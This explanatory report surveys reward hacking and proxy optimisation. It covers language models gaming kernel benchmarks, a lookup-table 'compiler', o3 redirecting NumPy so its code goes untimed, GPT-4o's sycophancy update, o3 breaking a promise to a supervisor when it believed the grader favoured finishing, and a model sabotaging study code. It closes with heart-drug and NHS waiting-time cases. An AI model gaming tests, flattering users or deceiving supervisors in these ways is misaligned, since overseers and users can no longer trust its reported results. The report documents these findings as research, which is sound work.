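**Uneven tuning** means that the kernel is fast on the measured cases and correct but slow elsewhere. For example, GPT-5.5 wrote a fast Fourier transform, a standard tool for analysing signals, with quick code for the measured sizes. For other sizes, it used a fallback that takes about N² steps for a line of N numbers, while a good method takes about N log N. For the hidden size of 256, that is roughly 65,000 steps instead of 2,000. The kernel ran at 2.95 times the original's speed on the measured cases and 0.23 times the original's speed on the hidden one.

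**Errors in untested code** can be tiny. Gemini wrote a complete version of the lookup kernel for a second prime, but one constant was off by 5 in about 9 billion. None of the measured cases used that version, so the error didn't affect the score. In a scientific task, Opus wrote special versions for problems with 8, 16 and 32 dimensions and used the 32-dimensional version for everything else, which gave wrong results for problems with 24 dimensions.

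**Leaks** happened because Gallego had mistakenly named the hidden case in three task descriptions. Four winning kernels contained code written for that case and passed, so they are among the 37 successes. To test whether the leak was responsible, Gallego reran the three tasks with each model, once with the mention and once without. Four of the kernels written with the mention had a special branch for the hidden case. Without the mention, the same models wrote no such branch on the same tasks.

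The leak's effect on speed is less clear. Three of those four kernels ran more than ten times as fast as the original on the hidden case with or without the mention. GPT-5.5's kernel for lattice cryptography dropped from 2.31 times the original speed to 0.68 times without the mention, which Gallego takes as evidence that the leak had concealed a failure. But on the same task, Gemini's kernel rose from 0.54 to 2.17 times the original speed without the mention, and Opus's went from giving wrong answers to running 2.29 times as fast as the original. Each condition was run only once, so chance could explain changes of this size.

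**Overfitting to the measured data** can happen without special code for any particular case. The bucket task adds up the points in each bucket. The points were spread evenly in the measured data, and Gemini gave each bucket to a single worker. In the hidden data, about 38% of the points went to one bucket, so one worker had to process them one at a time while others waited. An average can also conceal slowdowns on some inputs. Opus's kernel for simulating a magnet averaged 1.13 times the original's speed, although it was 4% slower on both of the larger grids, so it must have been nearly 60% faster on the smallest. It was 6% slower on the hidden grid.

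The harmless cases had almost no room for improvement. In the wave simulation, the original kernel already ran at 97% of the hardware's maximum on the hidden case.

### How firm is the 30%?

All the results come from one chip, an Apple M1 Pro, and from one search per model and task. The 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is roughly 20% to 44% if we treat the 53 wins as independent, but they aren't fully independent because the three models worked on the same tasks. Gallego repeated three of Opus's cryptographic searches. One gave nearly the same kernel and result, the sumcheck search gave the same loss in a different way, and the carry-less search produced no win.

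Timing is also imprecise. In the scientific tasks, Gallego found that speeds on the hidden case, as a share of the hardware's maximum, could shift by tens of percentage points between sessions, and so compared kernels only within a session. Noise could explain some of the slowdowns of a few per cent, but not the kernels that ran at 0.23 or 0.34 times the original's speed.

The types depend on judgement too. A language model, Claude Fable 5, did the grading, and Gallego reviewed it. A second model, working without the first grades, gave the same grade to 15 of 21 kernels and agreed on whether the kernel had gamed the test for 18 of 21. One disagreement was over carry-less multiplication, which the second model counted as overfitting.

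The rate also depends on how much the hidden case differs from the measured ones. Gallego chose cases that changed something important, such as the prime or the spread of the data. More similar cases would probably have caught fewer failures.

### Self-improving code agents

A larger study found much higher rates. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, presented at a workshop of the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 in a search that repeatedly edits code and builds on the highest-scoring versions. The researchers ran three 100-step searches for each combination of task, model and search settings. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) reprint the full paper in *SpecBench* as an earlier version of their work.

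The study used two benchmarks:

- **KernelBench:** 43 kernels used in neural networks. The proxy was the speed of the kernel on its own. The real measure was how fast a whole model trained with the kernel built in.
- **ALE-Bench:** 10 problems such as scheduling and packing. The proxy was the score on a small set of examples, and the real measure was the score on the full hidden set.

The researchers counted a result as reward hacking if the proxy improved and the real measure did not. This happened in 73.8% of KernelBench optimisations and 46.8% of ALE-Bench ones.

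On KernelBench, the problem grew as the search went on. After 10 steps, the share of tasks that had improved on the proxy was 26.4 percentage points higher than the share that had improved on the real measure. After 100 steps, the gap was 57.8 points. This is not quite the reward-hacking rate, because tasks that improve only on the real measure reduce the gap. The gap probably grew because early steps find most of the genuine gains, and later steps increasingly find changes that help only the proxy.

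More optimisation doesn't always increase reward hacking. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes a process that repeatedly rewrote the code surrounding a language model and selected versions by a numerical grade. The researchers then tested successive versions on 38 combinations of kernel and training task that were not used in the grade. Reward hacking declined in later versions, although the grade never measured it. The test doesn't show which rewrites caused the decline. Improving the agent that writes kernels is also a different kind of search from pushing harder on one kernel's score.

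The workshop study also tried self-critique, in which the model periodically reviewed its search history and judged whether it was exploiting the benchmark. If it found a problem, later prompts included a warning, but the score stayed the same. The table gives the reward-hacking rate averaged over the three models.

| When the model reviewed its search | KernelBench | ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
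| After a random 10% of steps | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After a random 15% of steps | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After a random 20% of steps | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Two of the settings cut the KernelBench rate by 17 and 19 points. But there is no obvious reason why reviewing 15% of steps should help when 10% and 20% do not, so part of the pattern may be chance. Reviewing each new best score gave the lowest rate on KernelBench and the highest on ALE-Bench. One possible reason is that some kernel exploits, such as switching off a calculation that training needs, are visible when a model reviews its own code, while a program that happens to suit a small set of examples may look normal.

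### Why the rates differ

Gallego's 30% is a share of wins, while the workshop study's rates are shares of all optimisations. Gallego's rate across all 65 searches is 25%.

The real measures also differ. A kernel can be faster without making a noticeable difference to a whole model. If it accounts for 1% of training time, running it 23% faster saves only about 0.2% of the total, and timing noise could turn that into an apparent loss. By the workshop study's definition, this would count as reward hacking, but Gallego would probably call it harmless. So the 73.8% is good evidence that a kernel's own speed poorly predicts the benefit to the user, but it may greatly overstate how often the models exploited a flaw. Some of the ALE-Bench failures are probably due to luck in choosing the best of many candidates on a few examples.

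A third definition depends on how the code works. GSO is a benchmark in which models speed up real software libraries. In *Hungry, hungry reward hackers, and how we catch them*, Shetty and Jain (2025) had GPT-5 compare each proposed change with the tests and an expert's solution. GPT-5 judged each change several times independently, and the majority verdict was used. On average, 30% of attempts were reward hacks. Many of these failed the correctness tests, but 18% of all attempts were hacks that passed. For o3, an OpenAI model, the share of attempts that were passing hacks was as high as 30%.

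Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced one of them. The task was to select rows from a table, which is about 100 times faster if the row numbers are consecutive. The expert's solution checks every number, while Sonnet's checks only the first, middle and last. If someone asks for rows 0, 1, 2, 7 and 4, those three numbers fit a consecutive list, so Sonnet's program returns row 3 instead of row 7. The benchmark's tests included consecutive, reversed and random lists, but no non-consecutive list that fit at those three positions.

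| Study | What counts as a false gain | Share of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallego | At least 5% faster on the measured cases, but not on the hidden one | 53 wins | 30% |
| *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, KernelBench | Kernel is faster alone, but the whole model trains no faster | All optimisations | 73.8% |
| *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, ALE-Bench | Better on a few examples, but not on the full set | All optimisations | 46.8% |
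| Shetty and Jain | GPT-5 judges the change to be a hack, and it passes the correctness tests | All attempts | 18% |

GSO counts an attempt as a success only if it achieves at least 95% of the expert's speed-up. Under that rule, the rate of hacks falls to between 1% and 5%, so most hacks were too crude to reach that threshold. Shetty and Jain checked hundreds of the flagged changes by hand, which helps limit false alarms but is less useful for finding hacks that GPT-5 missed.

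### When the evaluator accepts nonsense

In some other experiments, the score itself left out an essential requirement, so a hidden case would not have helped. In *Let the Barbarians In*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) used evolutionary searches similar to AlphaEvolve on ten problems in computer systems. One problem involved a mixture-of-experts model, a language model containing many sub-networks called experts, only some of which process any given piece of text. A load balancer sets how many copies of each expert there are and which processors they run on. Half of its score came from how fast it ran and half from balance, which is the average load on a processor divided by the highest load, so 1 is perfect.

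One search achieved a high balance by giving 97% of the experts zero weight. In a model with 256 experts, that would leave about eight to arrange. Balancing the load was easy because the program ignored almost all of it. Cheng and colleagues fixed the evaluator by requiring at least one copy of every expert.

The project also produced a real improvement, a balancer that sorts the experts by load and assigns them to processors in a zigzag. With four processors, the first four experts go to processors 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the next four to 4, 3, 2 and 1, so the processor with the heaviest expert also gets the lightest of the second group. The new balancer balanced the load as well as the best earlier program and took 1.51 milliseconds instead of 19.5, a 13-fold speed-up.

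Cheng and colleagues found similar exploits in other tasks. A program for copying data between cloud services cut its costs by 90% by leaving out some of the data. Another program, which placed models on processors, deleted the variable that held the memory limit, caught the resulting error and kept running. In both cases, the language model could rewrite the whole file. Exploits were less common when it could edit only marked sections.

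Georgiev and colleagues use the term "cheating phenomenon" for cases where AlphaEvolve exploits approximate checks in mathematics. For example, if a function must never fall below zero but the evaluator checks its value only at whole numbers, −sin²(πx) passes because it equals zero at each of them. It is negative everywhere else and reaches −1 halfway between whole numbers.

Other exploits change what the score means. A user interviewed for *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* described a program that created its own type of list and redefined "length" for it. Another user said runs that seemed to be going well were often cheating. Before a search began, a separate AI reviewer checked the set-up for loopholes and was good at catching the common ones.

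### Is "cheating" the right word?

Cheating usually means knowingly breaking a rule to gain an advantage. A search that keeps the higher-scoring program can't knowingly break a rule, and Gallego didn't ask for gaming in any of the prompts. Gallego also proves that, if programs can recognise the test cases, such a search can inflate a score even when each round reveals only which of two programs did better. The slowdown in carry-less multiplication can also be explained without any intent to cheat. Opus proposed a reasonable change that scored well, and nobody had timed the case it slowed down.

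But selection alone doesn't explain all the results. Ten to fifteen rounds allow only light selection, and random edits would almost never produce a working branch for d = 2. Opus proposed that branch and gave the benchmark as its reason. GPT-5.5 justified another branch by saying "the benchmark sizes are already known". The models were clearly aiming at the measured cases, but they did so openly, and the prompt had told them exactly how the score would be calculated.

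Whether such a branch is a fault depends on the goal. Programmers often write fast code for common cases and slower code for rare ones. The eightfold speed-up is real for someone who needs only the measured sumcheck cases, but the original code is better for the hidden case. The task descriptions specified kernels that work in general but gave no credit for speed outside the measured cases.

"Cheating" is a fairer description of code that defeats the measurement, because no user could want that, whatever cases they cared about. In one GSO task, o3 was asked to speed up NumPy, a library for numerical calculation. Instead, it made Python load a different copy of NumPy, so the benchmark never timed the code that o3 was supposed to improve.

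Zhao and colleagues describe an even clearer example from SpecBench, where agents build whole programs and are scored on the share of visible tests their programs pass. Asked to write a compiler for the C language, one agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table, and wrote a "compiler" that looked up the answers. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same search, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search selected the lookup version because it scored higher.

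Deliberate exploits like this were rare in SpecBench. More often, an agent wrote parts that passed their own tests but didn't work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, which combined several features in one query. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler under close, continuous human supervision, using a standard suite of more than 900 test programs. The compiler passed them all but still accepted many invalid programs it should have rejected. This was a gap in the tests rather than cheating, because the suite contained only valid programs.

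If the main problem is that models propose exploits, better instructions or training might solve it, though training on rewards may have made such proposals more common in the first place. If the main problem is that selection favours exploits, the score has to change, as it did for the load balancer. The mixed results of self-critique suggest that asking a model to watch for exploits is not enough. They don't separate the two causes, however, because a model may fail to recognise an exploit. A more direct test would be to compare how often models propose exploits with how often those exploits survive selection. Gallego's failure rate covers only the final kernels, but the published data include every candidate from every round, so other researchers could make that comparison.

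## What do AI systems learn when they are rewarded for the wrong thing?

Unlike the searches in the last section, which changed only the programs a language model wrote, reinforcement learning changes the model itself. If the reward is a poor proxy for the goal, the model can learn a habit and carry it into tasks that nobody scored.

### Early cases

In 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI described a program that had learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players try to finish ahead of the other boats. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course but none for moving along it, and OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect how well the program raced. The program found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished, yet the program scored about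 20% more on average than human players.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 such stories from the work of more than 100 researchers. In one, a program playing a video game sought out drug-induced hallucinations inside the game, which were mistaken for success. Another is about the second game the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line, in a pattern that players learn to use only on the third or fourth. Some people thought the operator had made a mistake, but the move helped AlphaGo win.

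Reinforcement learning produced both the burning boat and AlphaGo's celebrated Go move. AlphaGo was rewarded for winning, which was also what its makers wanted, so an unexpected way to win was a discovery. The collection can't show how common either kind of surprise is, because its stories were chosen for being surprising.

### Optimising against a model of human judgement

Developers train chatbots using scores from reward models, which learn from people's choices between pairs of answers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when training optimises too strongly for these scores.

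Researchers used a fixed "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) in place of human judgement. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and recorded both scores. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

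The researchers optimised in two ways. Best-of-n draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the language model. To compare the two, they measured how far the answers had moved from those of the original model with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)),

where π(y) and π₀(y) are the probabilities of answer y after and before optimisation, and the average runs over answers produced after it. For best-of-n, D equals ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 for 1,000 answers and 10.0 for 60,000.

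With d = √D, and with the gold score R counted from its starting value, the fitted curves were

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d).

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Roughly, α sets the early gain and β sets how fast the proxy's faults reduce that gain. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The other curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance.

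Suppose, with made-up numbers, that α is 1 and β is 0.2 for best-of-n. The gold score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which takes about 1,400 answers. With 60,000 answers it is still 1.16, and the whole gain is lost only at about 200 billion. Picking the best of many answers is therefore a fairly forgiving way to use a flawed proxy. If β were half as large, the peak would be twice as high.

Larger proxies had smaller values of β, and proxies trained on more comparisons also did better. The best-of-n curve, fitted on up to 1,000 answers, predicted the results for 60,000 well. A larger language model gained less from optimisation because it started from better answers, but its gold score did not peak earlier. Developers commonly subtract a penalty from the proxy score for moving away from the original model. In this experiment, the penalty improved the gold score no more than stopping earlier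 would have.

The gold model is a convenient stand-in for people, but it is a reward model of the same general kind as the proxies. People are less consistent and may notice faults that both models miss. The formulas are best read as descriptions of one set-up, and they don't show where the peak lies for a new model judged by real users.

Rafailov and colleagues (2024) later found a similar rise and fall in methods that train a language model directly on preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. It sometimes happened before the model had gone through its training data once. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) extends the explanation to automatic checks such as unit tests. Any evaluator gives some very different answers the same score. For example, a correct proof and an invented argument that reaches the right result can get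 the same score, and training then favours whichever is easier to produce.

### The GPT-4o update

A version of this problem appeared in ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people used. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. Users soon noticed that the model flattered them and agreed too readily. OpenAI said the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

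In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*, published that May, OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believed the new reward had weakened the main one, which had been limiting flattery.

Training can favour flattery even when nobody intends to reward it. Suppose the main reward gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings have a weight of w and the main reward 1 − w, the frank answer scores 0.8 − 0.3w and the flattering one 0.6 + 0.3w. The frank answer scores higher when w is below one third, but raising w above that makes training favour the flattering answer, even though neither reward has changed.

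The tests before release missed the same problem. Automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, and the company released the update.

OpenAI's explanation is plausible but tentative. The update also changed how the model used memory and added newer data. OpenAI thought that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have combined to cause the problem. It published no comparison that isolates the effect of the ratings.

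### How often do models exploit a test?

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, measured exploits in 13 language models working as agents with access to files and a command line. The tasks include cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. Each can be done honestly or through a shortcut, such as copying an answer from a file left beside the task, skipping a required step or altering the code that measures the result. The instructions don't mention cheating or monitoring.

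Thaman scored success and exploitation separately, so a run could count as both correct and exploitative. Thaman flagged exploits by applying fixed rules to the record of each run. A manual check of 50 flagged runs found three false alarms, and a check of 50 others found no missed exploits. The hard versions of the tasks have the same shortcuts as the standard ones but take more steps to complete honestly, a median of 23 instead of 12.

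| Model | Success | Exploits, standard tasks | Exploits, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 82.0% | 0.6% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.1% | 0.8% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0% | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% | 4.6% | 9.7% |
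| o1 | 86.7% | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3-mini | 82.6% | 7.1% | 13.8% |
| o4-mini | 84.8% | 8.4% | 15.2% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The most informative comparison is between DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which share an architecture and initial training on text. V3 then learned mainly from examples of good answers, while R1-Zero learned by reinforcement alone. R1-Zero exploited the tasks in 13.9% of cases and V3 in 0.6%. The published confidence intervals are consistent with roughly 38 exploits for R1-Zero and 2 for V3, in about 275 scored attempts each, and chance can't plausibly explain a difference that large. Thaman also reports a similar gap in each of the four families of tasks, but those figures deserve less weight because they give V3 a rate above zero in all four families, which is impossible with only two exploits.

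The two models differ in everything that happened after the initial training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. R1-Zero also didn't go through the later training stages that make a model suitable for the public. The two Claude 4.5 models had reinforcement learning as part of a broader process, but exploited none of the standard tasks. Opus 4.5 had the highest success rate of all, so exploitation isn't just a by-product of skill.

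More direct evidence comes from *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, which describes models trained on four games with built-in flaws, including a proxy measure and a test that the model grades itself. The models often learned to exploit the flaws without being told to.

Exploits were more common when honest work was harder. All 13 models had higher rates on the hard tasks, though the increase for each of the two Claude 4.5 models is too small to be convincing on its own. Rates also jumped when Thaman linked five tasks in a row. The grader checks the fifth task, unlike the first four, against data the agent can't see, so the agent can no longer confirm that its work is right.

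When models showed their reasoning, they explicitly justified 72% of their exploits, usually as a sensible way to save time. One model planned to invent plausible results because the checker looked only at their format. We can't tell from this one decision whether the model tries to satisfy checkers in general.

### What reward does to a model

It is tempting to say that a model trained on a reward wants the reward. Alex Turner (2022) argued against this in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*. His point is easiest to see in the simplest rule for reinforcement learning,

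change in θ = η × R × ∇ log π(a | s).

θ stands for the model's parameters and η for the size of the step. The last term is the direction to move the parameters to make action a more likely in situation s. The reward R only multiplies the step, so the model doesn't need to receive it as input or represent it in any way. Reward strengthens whatever calculation led to the action, and the trained model's aims, if it has any, depend on what that calculation was.

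In a well-known experiment, researchers rewarded a program for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a game level. When they later moved the coin, the program still ran to the right. Because going right had always earned the same reward as seeking the coin, the program had learned to go right rather than to pursue the coin or the reward.

Turner concluded that a capable system need not seize control of its own reward, which people had worried was inevitable. Training can strengthen only what a model does, so it can't reinforce tampering in a model that has never tampered. A model that had learned the goal of, say, keeping rooms tidy would also have a reason to avoid tampering, because the new rewards might train that goal away.

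The argument shows that training on reward does not automatically produce a system that pursues reward, though it still can. A language model could learn to pursue reward more easily than an agent trained on a coin game, because its training text includes discussions of graders, tests and reinforcement learning. It can therefore work out what the grader will reward and do that. If this calculation leads to high rewards, the rule above strengthens it like any other.

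### Testing what a model pursues

A *reward-seeker* is a model that chooses its actions based on what it believes its grader rewards. This differs from reward hacking, which can come from a narrow habit, such as always skipping difficult tests, without the model considering the grader. A reward-seeker behaves perfectly as long as it thinks the grader rewards good behaviour, so ordinary tests can't distinguish it from a model that cares about the task.

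Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believed. They took two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and office memos. One set of documents says that OpenAI's automatic grader prefers one way of writing a list in code and that users prefer another. The second set swaps the preferences. No document describes how AI models behave, so a copy can't simply imitate them. The measure is

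grader gap = R(grader wants f, users don't) − R(users want f, grader doesn't),

where R is the share of answers with feature f. A model that cares only about users should have a negative gap, and a reward-seeker a positive one. The opposition matters. When the documents described only one party's preference, models tended to infer that everyone else shared it.

The researchers first tried the method on models they had trained to please a particular party. It mostly identified the right party, but was unreliable for the model trained to please users. They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests. On short programming tasks, this training raised the average gap from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

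The main experiment used four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew during the run, whether the grader was compared with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. Gaps between pairs of parties that did not include the grader changed much less, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to everything they read. The rise was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

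They then replaced coding style with honesty. In one test, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but can finish the task only by using it. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task and leadership wants honesty | Believes the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The 87% is close to how often the late version broke the promise before it read any documents, so the documents didn't teach it to deceive. The belief that the grader rewards honesty almost stopped the deception, even though the same documents described OpenAI's leadership as preferring a finished task. This result is reassuring only as long as the model believes that someone is grading its honesty.

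OpenAI's shorter account of the study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, includes a case that needed no invented documents. When a user asked a late version of the model for a random odd number, and a stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers, the model answered 4.

OpenAI found that reasoning about the wider test or training situation increased during reinforcement learning in o3 and newer models. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading.

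The o3 result still comes from one training run, mostly on short tasks, and these versions lacked the safety training that the released o3 had. In December 2026, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* by vigji reported an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. Olmo's training may not have produced reward-seeking, or the model may not have absorbed the invented documents. Højmark and colleagues had warned that this ambiguity would make a negative result on a new model hard to interpret, since their own method had needed a lot of adjustment before it worked.

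### Which traits spread during training?

If reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more common in some models, it would help to know when. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026), from Apollo Research with co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for quantifying the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. It is meant to let researchers measure claims they have so far mostly argued about in words.

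The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies a similar idea, borrowed from population genetics. It predicts how far a behaviour will spread from how common it is before reinforcement learning and how much advantage it has under the reward. In the simplest textbook version, with two competing behaviours, the share p of one of them changes at the rate

dp/dt = s × p × (1 − p),

where s is its advantage. Suppose one behaviour starts at 10% and another at 0.1%. With the same advantage, the rarer one takes about three times as long to reach half of all answers, but with four times the advantage it gets there first. A behaviour that starts at zero never spreads, which is Turner's point about tampering in another form.

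The Beam researchers fitted one learning constant on a single run and used it to predict how much each part of the reward would rise in 318 runs. The predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the results, which is impressive for such a simple rule, but they covered only gains in reward. A reward-seeking model and a sincere one can give identical answers and earn identical rewards, and the rule then predicts no shift toward either.

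Varied training may favour reward-seeking over narrower habits. If 10,000 training steps are spread evenly over ten kinds of task, a habit that suits one kind gets about 1,000 steps of practice. If they are spread over 1,000 kinds, that habit gets only ten, while a strategy that works everywhere, such as pleasing the grader, can gain from all 10,000. In the toy mathematical model in *Physics of RL*, enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate by the end of training, however rare it is at the start. Van der Weij and colleagues' framework likewise predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments.

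Sincerely wanting to do what the developers intend is also a general strategy, so varied training would favour it too. These models are therefore better at explaining why a general aim may replace narrow habits than at explaining which aim it will be. That probably depends on how often seeking reward and following the developers' intent lead to different actions in training, and on which is rewarded more when they do. When a test has a loophole, for example, the reward favours a system that seeks reward.

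### Does learned cheating spread?

A model that learns to cheat on programming tests can also start to misbehave in other ways. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave a model information about ways to cheat, through invented documents or its prompt, and trained it on coding tasks that Anthropic uses to train its products, choosing ones where cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat, as expected. It also began to cooperate with malicious users, reason about harmful goals and pretend to share its developers' aims. It sometimes tried to sabotage the study's own code when asked to work on it.

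Nobody had rewarded any of this. One explanation is that the model learned something about what kind of system it was. In the text it had learned from, those who cheat when they know they shouldn't tend to do other bad things as well. A further experiment supports this explanation. It changed what cheating meant but left the actions and rewards much the same. When the training prompt told the model that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but much less of the other misbehaviour followed.

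Safety training on ordinary conversations only partly fixed the misbehaviour. The model then behaved well in tests that resembled conversations but still misbehaved in some tasks where it worked as an agent, which developers would have missed if they had tested it only by chatting.

*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* summarises a 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute, which trained open models of several sizes, from the Olmo 3 and gpt-oss families, on competitive programming problems. The models learned to cheat reliably, but the cheating did not consistently lead to other misbehaviour. The post also reports that models trained with reinforcement learning alone cheated without the severe effects. In its experiment, Anthropic had first given the model an account of cheating. If that account links the cheating to a wider idea of bad behaviour, it could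 explain the difference in results, but the studies also used different models and tasks.

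## Where has optimising a substitute measure harmed people?

Optimising a proxy has harmed people in medicine, public services and possibly social media. Some of these cases are much better documented than the GPT-4o update. In the clearest case, a trial found that drugs which improved patients' heart recordings more than doubled their death rate. Waiting-time targets in England harmed some patients but probably helped many more. Researchers have shown that a US health-care algorithm ranked patients badly and that Twitter's feed ranked posts badly, but they have measured the resulting harm less directly.

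### Heart drugs that raised deaths

Many people who survive a heart attack later have extra, early beats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. In *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*, Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991) explain that these beats are a risk factor for sudden death, and that doctors often treated them with drugs. The goal was to keep patients alive, and the proxy was the number of early beats. This proxy looked sensible because it predicted death, and doctors could quickly check on a heart recording whether a drug was reducing the number of early beats.

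The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether reducing the beats would save lives. According to Veeva's registry entry, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, 27 medical centres began assigning patients to treatments in June 1987. Doctors first gave patients the drugs openly to see who responded. Only those who responded entered the main trial, where they were randomly assigned a drug or a placebo, and neither they nor their doctors knew which.

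NEJM Journal Watch (1991) gives the final figures for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, after an average of ten months.

| Group | Patients | Deaths | Share who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encainide or flecainide | 755 | 63 | 8.3% |
| Placebo | 743 | 26 | 3.5% |

If the treated patients had died at the placebo group's rate, about 26 would have died instead of 63, a difference of roughly one extra death for every 21 people treated. Pratt and Moye's *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* reports that in the preliminary results, deaths from irregular heart rhythms were 3.6 times as common with the drugs as with the placebo. The drugs had suppressed the minor irregularities but made fatal ones more common.

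A randomised trial is unusually strong evidence here because ordinary observation could easily have suggested the opposite. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 2% of patients with strong hearts and 10% of those with weak hearts would die without treatment. A drug adds 3 percentage points to both risks but suppresses early beats only in strong hearts. Among treated patients, doctors would see 5% of those with suppressed beats die and 13% of the others, and might conclude that the drug was saving lives. Random assignment prevents this mistake because it puts similar shares of strong and weak hearts in the treated and untreated groups.

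The trial had other strengths. It measured deaths, which are hard to misjudge. Every participant had already responded to a drug, so a failure to suppress the beats can't explain the result. Chance is also unlikely to explain it. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) reports that 90% of treated patients and 95% of those on the placebo were alive after a year. If the drugs made no difference, a gap that large would occur in about six trials out of 10,000.

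The investigators stopped both drugs in April 1989 and continued with a third, moricizine. They stopped that part early too, in August 1991. The journal article *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* explains that too many patients had died of heart problems in their first two weeks on moricizine, and that a long-term benefit looked unlikely. The American College of Cardiology concluded that doctors should not use encainide or flecainide after a heart attack in patients whose irregular beats cause few or no symptoms.

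This is an example of the causal mechanism, one of the four described earlier. Early heartbeats were a good sign of which patients were at risk, but suppressing them with these drugs did not remove the risk and added a new one. The trial does not show how many patients the drugs killed in ordinary practice, where doctors were already prescribing them.

### Waiting times in the English health service

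Unlike the early beats, hospital managers can respond to being measured. From 2001 the government gave a yearly rating of zero to three stars to trusts in England's National Health Service (NHS), the bodies that run hospitals and ambulance services. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes this as a system of "targets and terror", in which the government published the ratings and managers risked losing their jobs over poor results.

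The goal was prompt, good care. The main proxies were waiting times, which made sense because long waits had been a problem for 40 years and patients disliked them. Hospitals had to deal with emergency patients within four hours and limit the wait for planned admissions. Ambulances had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes.

Reported performance improved a great deal:

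- **Emergency departments:** the share of patients who spent more than four hours there fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004, although more people were using them. The National Audit Office, which audits government spending, also found evidence that shorter stays had made patients more satisfied.
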